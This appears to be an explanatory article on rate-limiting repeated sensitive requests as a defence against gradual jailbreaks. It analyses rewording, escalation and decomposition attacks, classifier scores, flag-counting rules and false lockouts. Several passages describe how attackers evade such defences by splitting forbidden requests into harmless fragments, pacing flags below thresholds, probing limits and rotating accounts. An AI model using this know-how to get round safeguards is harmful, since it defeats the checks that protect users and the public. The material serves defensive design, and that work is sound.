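# Rate-limiting repeated queries on restricted topics as a defence against gradual jailbreaks

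## Gradual jailbreaks and limits on repeated sensitive requests

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for such help, such as requests for working malware. Many also add a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that blocks requests or answers that look harmful. The chat model receives the current conversation, the classifier often receives only the latest message, and neither has access to what the same person asked yesterday or in another window. A gradual jailbreak exploits this by using many requests instead of one. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the expert report of that name, lists rephrasing requests and splitting them into smaller steps among the ways users can still obtain harmful output.

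One defence is for the service to count each user's requests on restricted topics, and to slow, warn or block the user once the count passes a threshold. Banks do something similar when a cash machine keeps a card after three wrong codes, which stops a thief from trying all ten thousand four-digit codes. But a bank knows for certain that a code was wrong, whereas a classifier can only estimate whether a request is suspicious, and honest users ask about restricted topics too.

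### Repeated attempts, escalation and decomposition

Suppose a shop has told its customer-service bot to refuse to reveal a confidential rule: staff may take 15% off an order worth more than £80 if it arrives more than ten days late. A customer wants to know the rule.

A customer can try to get a restricted answer by repeatedly rewording the request. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred wordings have about a 63% chance of producing the answer. Each attempt states the forbidden aim more or less openly, so the classifier has a fair chance of flagging it, and repeated attempts leave many flags.

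Escalation takes place within a single conversation. The customer begins by asking about delivery times, then about how staff handle complaints, and eventually about the terms of the discount. Each message goes only a little further than the one before, and the bot's earlier answers become part of the context for its next one. Few messages are flagged, and the flags come late. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that scores risk across a whole conversation. In more than 70% of the attacks, it first refused at the second turn or later.

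Decomposition avoids asking the forbidden question. In separate chats, the customer asks whether a £70 order that is twelve days late qualifies for a discount, then a £90 order that is twelve days late, then a £90 order that is five days late. With enough such answers, the customer can work out the rule. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let *O* be a safety check that returns 1 for a request it judges safe and 0 for one it judges unsafe. A forbidden aim *I* has *O*(*I*) = 0. The attacker splits it into fragments *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *O*(*x*ᵢ) = 1 for every fragment, while the answers taken together are enough to achieve *I*. A clean decomposition therefore raises no flags. The fragments can also arrive in any order and need not share a conversation, so a conversation-level check has no escalation to detect.

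In practice the three forms mix. Someone whose fragment is refused will probably reword it, which adds a flag. Still, a defence that counts flags affects repeated attempts most and well-made decompositions hardly at all. A service can try to catch the fragments of a decomposition by flagging every request that touches the topic, not only those that look like misuse. The count then includes them, but also questions from nurses, students and security engineers.

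### What a check on single requests misses

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this blind spot in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They assembled difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, and had a small model without safeguards split them into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of the whole questions and 48.3% of the parts.

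A separate classifier did little better at recognising the parts. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, on prompts from several jailbreak methods and from decomposition. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly drawn harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly drawn harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the decomposed ones, rising to 0.89 and 0.76 after further training on a sample of the same attacks. The test was strict because the harmless prompts were also fragments of questions about hazardous subjects, though of questions that leading models almost always answer. A service with biologists among its customers has to make much the same distinction.

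Even the higher figures are weaker evidence of protection than they seem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, concludes that a good average score does not show protection at the low false-positive rates that public services need. It recommends first setting a strict limit on false positives, then measuring how much of each family of attacks the detector still finds.

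Results for escalation are more mixed. Checking each request separately catches some gradual attacks, but how many depends on the attacker's method and the model behind the check. Ma and colleagues applied two defences designed for single messages separately to every turn of a conversation. Both stopped nearly all attacks by Tempest, an automated method that explores many branches of a conversation. Against X-Teaming, in which several models plan the conversation together, both let most attacks through on one of the two target models, Qwen2.5-7B.

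### Ordinary and topic-specific rate limits

Most commercial services already limit requests, but for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that the limits on its programming interface are meant to stop anyone from flooding the service, share capacity fairly and keep the load on its machines manageable. OpenAI limits the number of requests and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per minute or per day. The limits apply to an organisation or a project, not to individual users, and OpenAI usually raises them as the customer spends more.

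A general rate limit applies regardless of what a request is about. A firm translating a million product descriptions can reach it without asking anything sensitive, while a patient attacker may never reach it. In their main comparison, Brown and colleagues allowed each attack twelve calls to the target model per task. A limit of twenty requests a minute, which OpenAI uses as an example, would allow all twelve in the first minute.

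A topic-specific rate limit counts only the flagged requests each user makes in a given period. OpenAI described a similar measure in a June 2026 help page. If an account had recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems rated as potentially risky, every request from that account could face extra checks, whatever its subject. The translation firm could send any number of texts without reaching a topic-specific limit, while a microbiologist might reach it in an afternoon of modest use.

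### The five parts of the defence

Any limit of this kind has five parts: a classifier that flags requests, an identity that the service records each flag against, a counter, a threshold and a response. Suppose that when an account reaches five flags within 24 hours, the shop closes its bot to that account for the rest of the day and refers the customer to staff.

The customer logs in and asks when a parcel will arrive. The classifier doesn't flag the question, so the counter stays at zero. The customer then asks for the confidential discount rule. The classifier flags this request, and the service records the flag on the customer's account, raising the counter to one. The customer rewords the request five times. The classifier misses one of these attempts, so the sixth attempt overall brings the count to the threshold of five, and the bot blocks the customer from asking anything else, including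 about the parcel.

If the wording that escaped the classifier was also the one that the bot answered, the customer had the rule before the counter reached five. A limit can only stop attacks that fail and are flagged several times before they succeed. It also would not have stopped the customer who asked a dozen innocent questions about hypothetical orders, because that customer's count would still be zero. But a third customer, whose parcel really is late and who asks five times in annoyance why there is no discount, loses access. This is a false lockout, in which the service restricts a legitimate user because it flagged harmless requests.

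A classifier may refuse harmless requests because it reacts to single words. Ma and colleagues traced most of the unnecessary refusals in their system to this problem, as with "kill" in "kill the process", which means stopping a computer program. Without a counter, the user only has to reword the question, but a counter also adds each mistake to the total that triggers the limit.

A restriction affects everyone who shares the identity it is applied to. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and to the provider they may all look like one customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that developers send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead, but this identifies people much less reliably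 because the service may be unable to connect a visitor's new session with their earlier requests.

Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can trivially spread their requests over several accounts, and they designed a defence that does not rely on identity. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but they note that each new account takes effort and perhaps another payment method or identity check, and that the switching may itself look unusual. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to get more accounts, which varies from one service to another.

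A service adds up a user's flags and acts when the total reaches a threshold. It may count every flag equally or give serious ones more weight, and it may let old ones expire. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may at first delay an answer while it runs further checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A delay only makes a wrongly flagged user wait, so a service can impose one on weaker evidence than it would need for a block.

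### What the evidence has to establish

A limit is worth having if it makes attacks slow or expensive enough to deter people without shutting out too many legitimate users. Good results on one of these criteria are weak evidence of good results on the other.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a way to express the delay. An attacker needs *r* answers from the model and, without safeguards, could obtain *Q* of them per day, which takes *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds a further time *E*(*r*). If *p*_pre and *p*_post are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards, then

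*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who needs sixty answers and gets twenty a day takes three days, and if evasion adds twelve days, the attack takes fifteen. Whether the extra twelve days prevent any harm depends on how long attackers are willing to continue, which the model represents as a distribution for experts to estimate.

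The paper also proposes a way to measure what account bans contribute to *E*(*r*). Testers paid to break the safeguards keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team that tries to get round the identity checks determines the size of the penalty. The developer in the example is hypothetical, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also concede that the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Limiting repeated requests offers little protection in such cases.

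Counting false lockouts requires legitimate traffic, especially matched benign requests, in which an honest user asks for the same information as an attack step. Attack data cannot replace this traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports an earlier test of a policy that intervenes on every later prompt in a stream after the first alarm, which amounts to a threshold of one. The test measured the policy's burden on streams of attacks, and the paper states that the comparison does not establish a low burden on benign traffic.

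Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Calculation and formal theory can show what follows from assumptions about how flags and retries behave. Controlled experiments attack real models, but they use test prompts instead of a service's customers. Providers' documents set out rules, which can change quickly. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the account-level trigger that the company had described in June. Market prices for accounts give a rough estimate of what a new identity costs.

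Users' reports show what a mistaken flag may look like to the person flagged. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes receiving a warning after ordinary work on web pages. The reply says that automated detection may have misclassified the work, but that only a manual review could confirm the cause. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist complains of being limited in half of their work. These complaints make false lockouts plausible, but nobody can tell from them how often lockouts happen, because satisfied users do not post and outsiders cannot check what the account sent.

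A provider could settle much of this with a trial, by applying the limit to some accounts but not to comparable others, then counting the attacks that succeeded and the legitimate users who lost access. As of late 2026, no provider appears to have published the results of such a trial.

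## How a limit is built and how its threshold is chosen

Without trial results, a service has to choose its limit largely by calculation. Suppose a general-purpose chat service blocks an account at its fifth flag in seven days. A typical user sends 40 requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, which comes to 1.4 flags a week. These illustrative numbers are enough to work out how many honest users the limit would lock out and how long it would delay an attacker, though both results depend partly on how the service counts flags.

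### Counting rules

The simplest rule is a fixed window. The service counts flags, resets the count every Monday, and acts when the count reaches 5. An attacker who knows the reset time can raise eight flags within minutes without triggering the limit, four just before midnight on Sunday and four just after.

A sliding window closes this gap. The service stores the time of every flag, and when a new one arrives at time *t* it counts all flags since *t* − 7 days. For ordinary web traffic such a log takes too much memory and processing, according to Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, an engineer's account of the system at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. Cloudflare estimates the count from two totals instead:

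estimate = (count in previous window) × (share of that window still inside the period) + (count in current window).

With 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. In an analysis of 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or limited 0.003% of them. It treats requests as evenly spread over the previous window, which is a poor assumption for a handful of flags. If a user raised four flags last Monday and one more two days into this week, the formula gives 4 × 5/7 + 1 ≈ 3.9, although the last seven days contain only one flag. Flags are rare enough that a service can store the time of each one and count them exactly.

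A token bucket refills gradually. Each account starts with *B* tokens, every flag uses one, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again. If *b* tokens were left after the last flag and a time Δ*t* has passed, the next flag leaves

*b*′ = min(*B*, *b* + *r*Δ*t*) − 1.

The limit acts if a flag would make the token balance negative. With *B* = 4 and one new token every 1.75 days, a user can raise four flags at once and then one every 1.75 days. The long-run rate is still four a week, but someone who has used up the allowance gets part of it back within two days.

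Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains why Let's Encrypt made a similar change. Let's Encrypt issues the free certificates that many websites use to encrypt connections. Subscribers could use up a weekly limit in moments by repeating the same request, and then had to wait out the rest of the week. Letting them regain requests one at a time cut the wait for one of the limits to about 1.4 days. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses a token bucket for its ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

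A service can also give flags different weights and let them fade. It keeps a score *S*, which halves over every period *h*, and adds a weight *w* for each new flag:

*S*′ = *S* × 2^(−Δ*t*/*h*) + *w*.

Internet routers have used such a score for years against routes that repeatedly fail and return. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the usual settings. Withdrawing a route adds 1,000 points, changing its attributes adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. By default, Cisco's routers suppress a route above 2,000 points and restore it once its score falls to 750. A route with 3,000 points would therefore return after two half-lives, or 30 minutes. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a borderline route from switching on and off with each small change in its score.

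Averaging the scores of a user's messages does not work, as Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves in a few lines. If every message scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, twenty such messages have the same average as one, and the user never reaches the threshold. A sum does grow with persistence, but it also grows for any honest user who stays long enough. *SafeDream* (2026) therefore uses a method from quality control known as CUSUM, which adds up only the excess over a baseline:

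*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

Here Λₜ measures the risk of message *t*, κ is the average of that measure in harmless conversations, and the alarm goes off when *G*ₜ reaches a threshold *A*. A higher *A* means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Subtracting κ at each step has the same effect as refilling a token bucket, so an attacker can likewise continue indefinitely by keeping the average risk at or below κ.

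### Limits that refill and limits that do not

A limit that refills caps the speed of an attack, but an attacker who waits will eventually finish. In a token bucket, an account can raise at most *B* + *rt* flags in time *t* without triggering the limit, so an attack that raises *n* flags takes at least (*n* − *B*)/*r*. The example allows four flags a week, so an attack that raises 20 flags uses five weeks' allowance on one account. With the token bucket, the twentieth flag comes on day 28.

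If the count never falls, the limit caps the total number of flags instead. An account can raise only four flags in its lifetime, so the same attack needs five accounts. The price of those accounts then matters more than the attacker's patience. But at 1.4 false flags a week, a typical honest user would reach the fifth flag after about three and a half weeks, and almost every regular user would lose access within a few months. A lifetime limit is only practical if false flags are very rare or the service can clear them.

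After refusing once in a conversation, the defence built by Ma and colleagues refuses every later message in it, because evaluating another would only give an attacker a chance to craft one that gets through. This restricts honest users less than a lifetime limit on the account would, since they can open a new conversation, although an attacker can do the same.

### The password precedent

Limits on password guessing are much older than chatbots, and the reasoning behind them is unusually explicit. The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the number of people who would have to recover their accounts. It gives the example of a six-digit one-time code, which an attacker would have about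 a one in 10,000 chance of guessing in 100 attempts. NIST also suggests making users wait longer between attempts as they approach the maximum, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour, and clearing earlier failures after a successful login.

OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used security checklist, allows up to 100 failed attempts an hour on a single account. On its own, that limit would permit 876,000 guesses a year, enough for a 58% chance of hitting a six-digit one-time code. A limit of 100 attempts in total would give strong protection, but 100 an hour gives little, so the checklist combines the hourly limit with other measures, such as growing delays and blocks on common passwords.

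Like a bank checking a card's code, the service can check for certain whether a password is right or wrong. A correct password is good evidence that the user is the account's owner, so the service can then clear its count of wrong attempts. Someone who is guessing cannot clear the count this way, but the owner's next login will clear it for them.

A login system can clear its count of failed attempts after a correct password, which is evidence that the user is legitimate. No question to a chatbot offers comparable evidence. If the service cleared its count of flagged requests after every harmless question, an attacker would ask one after each flag. A failed password attempt also reveals almost nothing, whereas a flagged request that still gets an answer may complete one part of a forbidden task.

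Fingerprint and face recognition are a closer comparison because they also rely on a probabilistic judgement. NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000. After five consecutive failures, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50, the system disables biometric login and offers another method, such as a PIN, if one is available. Systems that can also detect fakes may allow twice as many failures. At the maximum error rate, an impostor who made 50 attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of getting in. A chat service could similarly offer flagged users another route, letting them verify their identity or profession instead of simply blocking them.

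### How many honest users a limit locks out

If flags arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly *k* flags is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, so the chance of a false lockout is

P(*N* ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

For the typical user, λ is 40 × 7 × 0.005 = 1.4, and the formula gives about a 1.4% chance of a lockout each week. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one lockout is 1 − 0.9857⁵², or about 53%.

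A biologist who also sends 40 requests a day, but whose work leads the classifier to flag 5% of them, would average 14 flags a week and have a 99.8% chance of being locked out in any given week. This would happen even though a 5% error rate would look respectable in a table of classifier results.

Almost all the users a limit restricts are honest, because attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker and the limit catches 90% of attackers. Among 10,000 users, it restricts on average 0.9 attackers and 9,999 × 1.43% ≈ 143 honest users, so about 0.6% of restricted users are attackers. A service with a million users would restrict more than 14,000 of them in a week to catch 90 attackers. The service could not sensibly treat a lockout as proof of misuse or have staff read every case.

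Published precision figures can be misleading when attacks are more common in the test set than in real use. Corll's scoring rule caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones, so 81.5% of the conversations it blocked were attacks. But more than one in twenty of the test conversations were attacks. If one in 10,000 were, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.75% of blocked conversations were attacks.

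Real alerts can be more reliable than that when the events are common or a service filters the alerts first. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and runs automatic checks on suspicious sessions before human analysts see them. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems, most often exposed credentials, and 49% to be false positives. The remaining 17% were genuine attack techniques used for harmless reasons, mainly by the company's own security testers. A count of flags alone could not have cleared those testers, because clearing them requires knowing who they are.

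### Moving the threshold

The table shows the results of the same Poisson calculation for other thresholds. The last column is for an attacker who stays one flag below the limit each week.

| Threshold (flags in a week) | Typical user locked out | Biologist locked out | Weeks needed to raise 20 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 96.8% | 3 |
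| 24 | practically 0% | 0.9% | 1 |

Raising the threshold from five to eight nearly eliminates false lockouts of typical users but shortens the attack from five weeks to three. If the limit still caught 90% of attackers, they would make up about 46% of restricted users, up from 0.6%. It would probably catch fewer, since an attacker who raises six flags a week would now escape. The 46% figure also assumes that all honest users are alike. If 100 of the 10,000 users were biologists like the one in the example, about 97 of them would still lose access each week, and attackers would make up less than 1% of restricted users.

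A service can also start from the delay it wants. If an attack raises *n* flags and should take at least *D* weeks, the service can allow *n*/*D* flags a week. In a hypothetical case described by Clymer and colleagues, the developer commits to correcting a deployment within a month of seeing its risk rise towards the acceptable limit. Making attacks take well over a month would help, because the developer might fix the weakness before the attacker finished. But spreading 20 flags over ten weeks means allowing only two a week, and the resulting threshold of three locks out one in six typical users every week. The service also has to estimate *n*, which is close to zero for a well-made decomposition.

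Weighting flags by severity can both reduce lockouts of ordinary users and slow attackers. Suppose a minor flag (for a request that only touches a restricted topic) adds one point, a serious flag (for an open request for forbidden help) adds three, and a user is locked out at eight points in a week. If one in ten of the typical user's false flags is serious, the chance of a lockout falls from 1.4% to about 0.5%. If half of the attacker's 20 flags are serious, they total 40 points, and staying under the limit at seven points a week makes the attack take six weeks instead of five.

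But an attacker whose requests all look minor would need only three weeks, so the weights make the limit laxer for the most careful attackers. The weights also barely help the biologist, because minor flags alone usually add up to eight points, and the chance of a lockout is still about 98%.

Fixed weights can also make a limit very sensitive to small changes. Corll's rule takes the highest score of any message and adds a bonus that grows with the share of suspicious messages. When Corll raised the maximum bonus from 0.375 to 0.4, the share of attacks caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false positives barely changed. Many of the test attacks consisted entirely of messages scoring 0.3, so the new maximum bonus brought their total to exactly the 0.7 threshold. An attacker who found such a boundary could stay just below it.

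The most effective change for biologists is a separate, higher limit for vetted users. A threshold of 24 reduces biologists' chance of a lockout to 0.9%. If all 100 biologists apply and pass the vetting, combining this with a threshold of eight for everyone else would leave about two false lockouts a week among 10,000 users. But anyone who obtains a vetted account could raise all 20 flags within a week, so the service would have to rely on vetting to keep attackers out.

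Better analysis of requests may not be a substitute for vetting. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attackers who copy a model by querying it from many accounts, proves an upper bound on how often a detector can catch them. Suppose that in a given week, with probability π, a group of honest accounts sends requests that follow exactly the same statistical pattern as the attackers'. A detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α then catches the attackers with a probability of at most α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the service tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 10% of these attacks, whatever threshold it chooses. Information from outside the requests, such as proof of employment at a laboratory, can still distinguish the two groups.

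### When flags come in clusters

The Poisson formula assumes, often wrongly, that one flag does not make another more likely. Suppose a user again averages 1.4 false flags a week, but gets all of them during a sensitive project that takes up one week in ten. In that week the average is 14, so the chance of a lockout in a randomly chosen week is about 10% instead of 1.4%. The lockout also comes during the project, when the user most needs the service.

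Rewording makes a lockout more likely. If a user tries five wordings of each misunderstood request and all five are flagged, an average of 1.4 flags a week means 0.28 misunderstandings a week, each enough to trigger the limit. The weekly chance of a lockout is then 1 − e^(−0.28), or about 24%.

Internet engineers had a similar problem with unstable routes. A single change in a well-connected part of the network could reach a router as many separate messages, each of which added to the route's penalty. Well-connected sites were therefore penalised more heavily, and many operators switched the rule off. Based on a week of measurements, Pelsser and colleagues recommend keeping the rule but raising its threshold. With a threshold of 2,000 points, routers suppressed 13.16% of address blocks and update traffic fell by 47%. At 6,000 points, they suppressed 1.32% and traffic still fell by 19%, partly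 because a few very unstable routes produced much of it. If a few attackers similarly produced much of the abusive traffic, a service could raise its threshold with little loss of protection, but an attacker who paces requests to stay below the limit would not stand out.

A service could count a run of similar requests as a single flag, which would protect users who retry out of frustration. Corll instead raises the score for repetition, because persistent attackers also retry the same request. If at least three consecutive pairs of messages closely resemble each other, the rule adds 0.7 to the score, which is enough to block the conversation by itself. Similarity between messages isn't enough to distinguish a frustrated user from an attacker, so the service has to decide whether it would rather block some frustrated users or miss some attackers.

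A provider can also set the threshold without the Poisson formula. It could record the weekly flag counts of accounts it has checked and choose the value that only, say, 1% of them reach, which accounts for clusters of flags automatically. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors in a similar way. It sets each threshold at the 90% quantile of scores in a calibration set, then reports the false-positive rate on separate data, which may differ from the intended rate. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026), which covers a commercial detector of intruders searching company directories, instead caps the average number of false alarms per customer. The detector catches as many attacks as it can while averaging less than one false alarm a day at its low setting and less than half of one at its medium setting.

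Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. A chat service could do the same for a few weeks to see which users a proposed limit would have blocked. Reviewing those accounts would reveal the false lockouts, but not how attackers would adapt once the limit took effect.

### What each response reveals

The system's response at the threshold affects how much an attacker learns. A short delay reveals little, because it looks much like a slow response from a busy server. If a request fails the extra check that OpenAI runs during the delay, the user receives no text and learns that the request was unacceptable, but not how many flags the account has. Someone who timed many requests might still work out which wordings cause a delay.

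Honest users and attackers both learn more from a warning. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. An honest company can use that time to find the customer responsible. An attacker learns that the account is at risk and can stop, or switch to a new identity before losing access. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer temporarily suspends an account, then warns its user, and bans the account if the suspicious requests continue.

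An attacker who is temporarily blocked learns roughly where the threshold lies and, once access returns, how long the restriction lasts. In the example, an attacker who has kept a record of refusals could guess that the fifth one triggered the block and stop at four from then on. The guess may be wrong, since the classifier can also flag requests that are not refused. A permanent block reveals the same threshold, but the attacker loses the account and needs a new one to use the information.

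Services deliberately let clients see the status of an ordinary rate limit. Let's Encrypt tells a client exactly how long to wait before retrying, and Amazon's *Rate limits* page for Claude models states that every response includes the remaining allowance and the time of the next reset. This helps honest developers plan their traffic. If a service disclosed its count of flagged requests in the same way, an attacker could see after every request whether the classifier had caught it, and could use this to test wordings.

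Permanent blocks are also the hardest to undo when the service makes a mistake, and other people can exploit them. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of a US government security requirement, lists timed locks, locks that an administrator must lift, delays and notifications as responses to failed logins. It notes that automatic lockouts are mostly temporary because they can otherwise deny people service. Anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Likewise, a malicious user could get everyone who shares an identity with them blocked.

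Some defences act without telling the user. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a way to protect models against copying by leading suspicious users towards accurate but useless information, so that they waste their queries without meeting a refusal. The suspicion score rises with the number of queries in a session, long questions, and words such as "explain" and "which". With the published settings, a user whose questions all have these features triggers the defence about a seventh of the way through the query budget it assumes for an attacker. A medical student could easily ask such questions. Since the student would not be told that the defence had acted, they would have no reason to complain, and the service would not learn of its mistake.

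## What theory says about retries and multiple identities

The delays calculated so far assume that an attack raises a known number of flags, all on the same account. The number of flags depends partly on how often the attacker has to retry, and they add up only if the service can connect the requests.

### Independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

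1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18.5% after 4 attempts, 64% after 20 and 99.4% after 100. If the service flags every failure, an attacker can fail four times a week on each account without reaching the earlier limit of five flags in seven days. At that rate, 100 attempts take 25 weeks on one account or one week on 25 accounts.

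In a decomposition, every part has to get through. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give the formula for this case. If part *i* passes with probability *r*ᵢ and the attacker can try each part *R* times, the chance of obtaining all of them is

*V*_R = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)^*R*].

If a task has four parts and each attempt at a part passes half the time, the chance that all four parts pass is 6% with one attempt per part, 32% with two and 88% with five.

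Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. It overestimates when some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all forbidden requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the model never answers the other half. The average chance is still 5%, so the formula gives 99.4% after 100 attempts, but only about 50% of the requests have succeeded. The formula underestimates when attackers learn from refusals, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next.

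Sun and colleagues found signs of both. Against a monitor that keeps a running summary of related requests, attack success rose from 38% with one attempt per part to 52% with two and 68% with five. If attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, success would have been at least 61% with two attempts and 91% with five. In a separate simulation with 3,072 settings, an attacker who always presented requests the same way had a median success rate of 47.2% with one attempt per part. An attacker who had first learned from the service's decisions to allow or block requests reached 99.4%.

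### Query limits in statistical databases

Database designers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. A statistical database, such as a census, releases totals and averages but is supposed to keep individual records secret. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) describe a database of nine political donors in which users can ask only for the total given by everyone who shares some attribute. Donors in the sugar industry gave $120,000 and donors in the Northeast gave $90,000. Each group has three members, and two donors belong to both. Anyone who knows that the third Northeast donor gave $60,000 can work out that the third sugar donor gave $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000 = $90,000. With all twelve available totals, a user can calculate every donation without knowing any of them beforehand.

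One remedy is to restrict how much queries overlap. Suppose every query adds up exactly *k* records, no two queries share more than *r* records, and the user already knows *l* values. Dobkin and colleagues prove that finding another value takes at least

1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*

queries. To isolate one unknown record, the user has to cancel out all the other unknown ones, so each of those must appear in at least two queries. The first query brings in *k* records, and each later query can repeat at most *r* of them. With *k* = 100, *r* = 5 and no prior knowledge, the minimum is 21 queries, so a limit of 20 would keep every individual value secret.

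Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security Control Method For Databases*, judged the minimum too low to be a practical obstacle at typical settings. They also noted that the rule does not stop users from cooperating, so two people with 20 queries each have 40 between them. The rule also hurts honest researchers, who can no longer get statistics for both a group and part of it, such as all patients and the patients receiving one treatment.

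A database can also answer every query but add random noise to the results. Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how much noise is needed to protect privacy in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. According to the summary in Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, the necessary noise makes the database almost useless unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the number of records. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* later explained how, without that much noise or such a limit on queries, an attacker can recover secret information about nearly everyone from the answers to fairly simple questions. Keeping answers both accurate and private therefore requires a limit on queries, and the limit has to cover all the answers an attacker can combine, however many accounts they came through.

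### Leakage through permitted answers

The administrator of a database knows which numbers are secret and can calculate what a set of totals reveals about them. It is much harder to say how much a chatbot's answer about, say, fermentation contributes to a forbidden aim. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring it by the change in the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p*₀ before talking to the model and *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is

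*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

A rise from 25% to 90% gives 0.9 × ln 3.6 ≈ 1.15. Because the measure multiplies the logarithm by *p*₁, a rise from 10% to 90% scores a hundred times as high as one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

Glukhov and colleagues used this measure to compare decomposition with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewording a forbidden request. They selected multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama-Guard-3-8B flags as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. An attack typically took six exchanges. Decomposition leaked more on average in all four comparisons, though in one the difference could easily have been due to chance.

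The number of flags matters more for a rate limit. With one of the two attacking models, decomposition raised 0.34 flags per biology question and PAIR raised 1.15. An account allowed four flags a week could therefore pursue about 12 forbidden questions a week by decomposition, but only three or four with PAIR. With the other attacking model, decomposition raised 0.03 flags per question, so the same allowance would cover more than 130. These are averages for a single classifier on exam-style questions, which are probably easier to break up than a real project.

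Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on the total leakage from multiple queries. If no single answer can leak more than ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the model always gives the same answer to the same question. To keep the total below a fixed level, a service can therefore limit *k*, ε or both.

To limit ε, the service could randomly withhold answers. The paper's mechanism returns the model's answer with probability

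*t* = min(ε/*L*, 1),

where *L* is the most that any one answer could leak on average, and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty string. Suppose *L* is 0.1 and the service wants to keep total leakage below 0.5. If users can ask 100 questions, ε has to be 0.005 and they receive only 5% of the answers. If they can ask 10, they receive half. The usefulness of the model falls in the same proportion for honest users, so a strict limit on the number of questions lets the service answer more of them.

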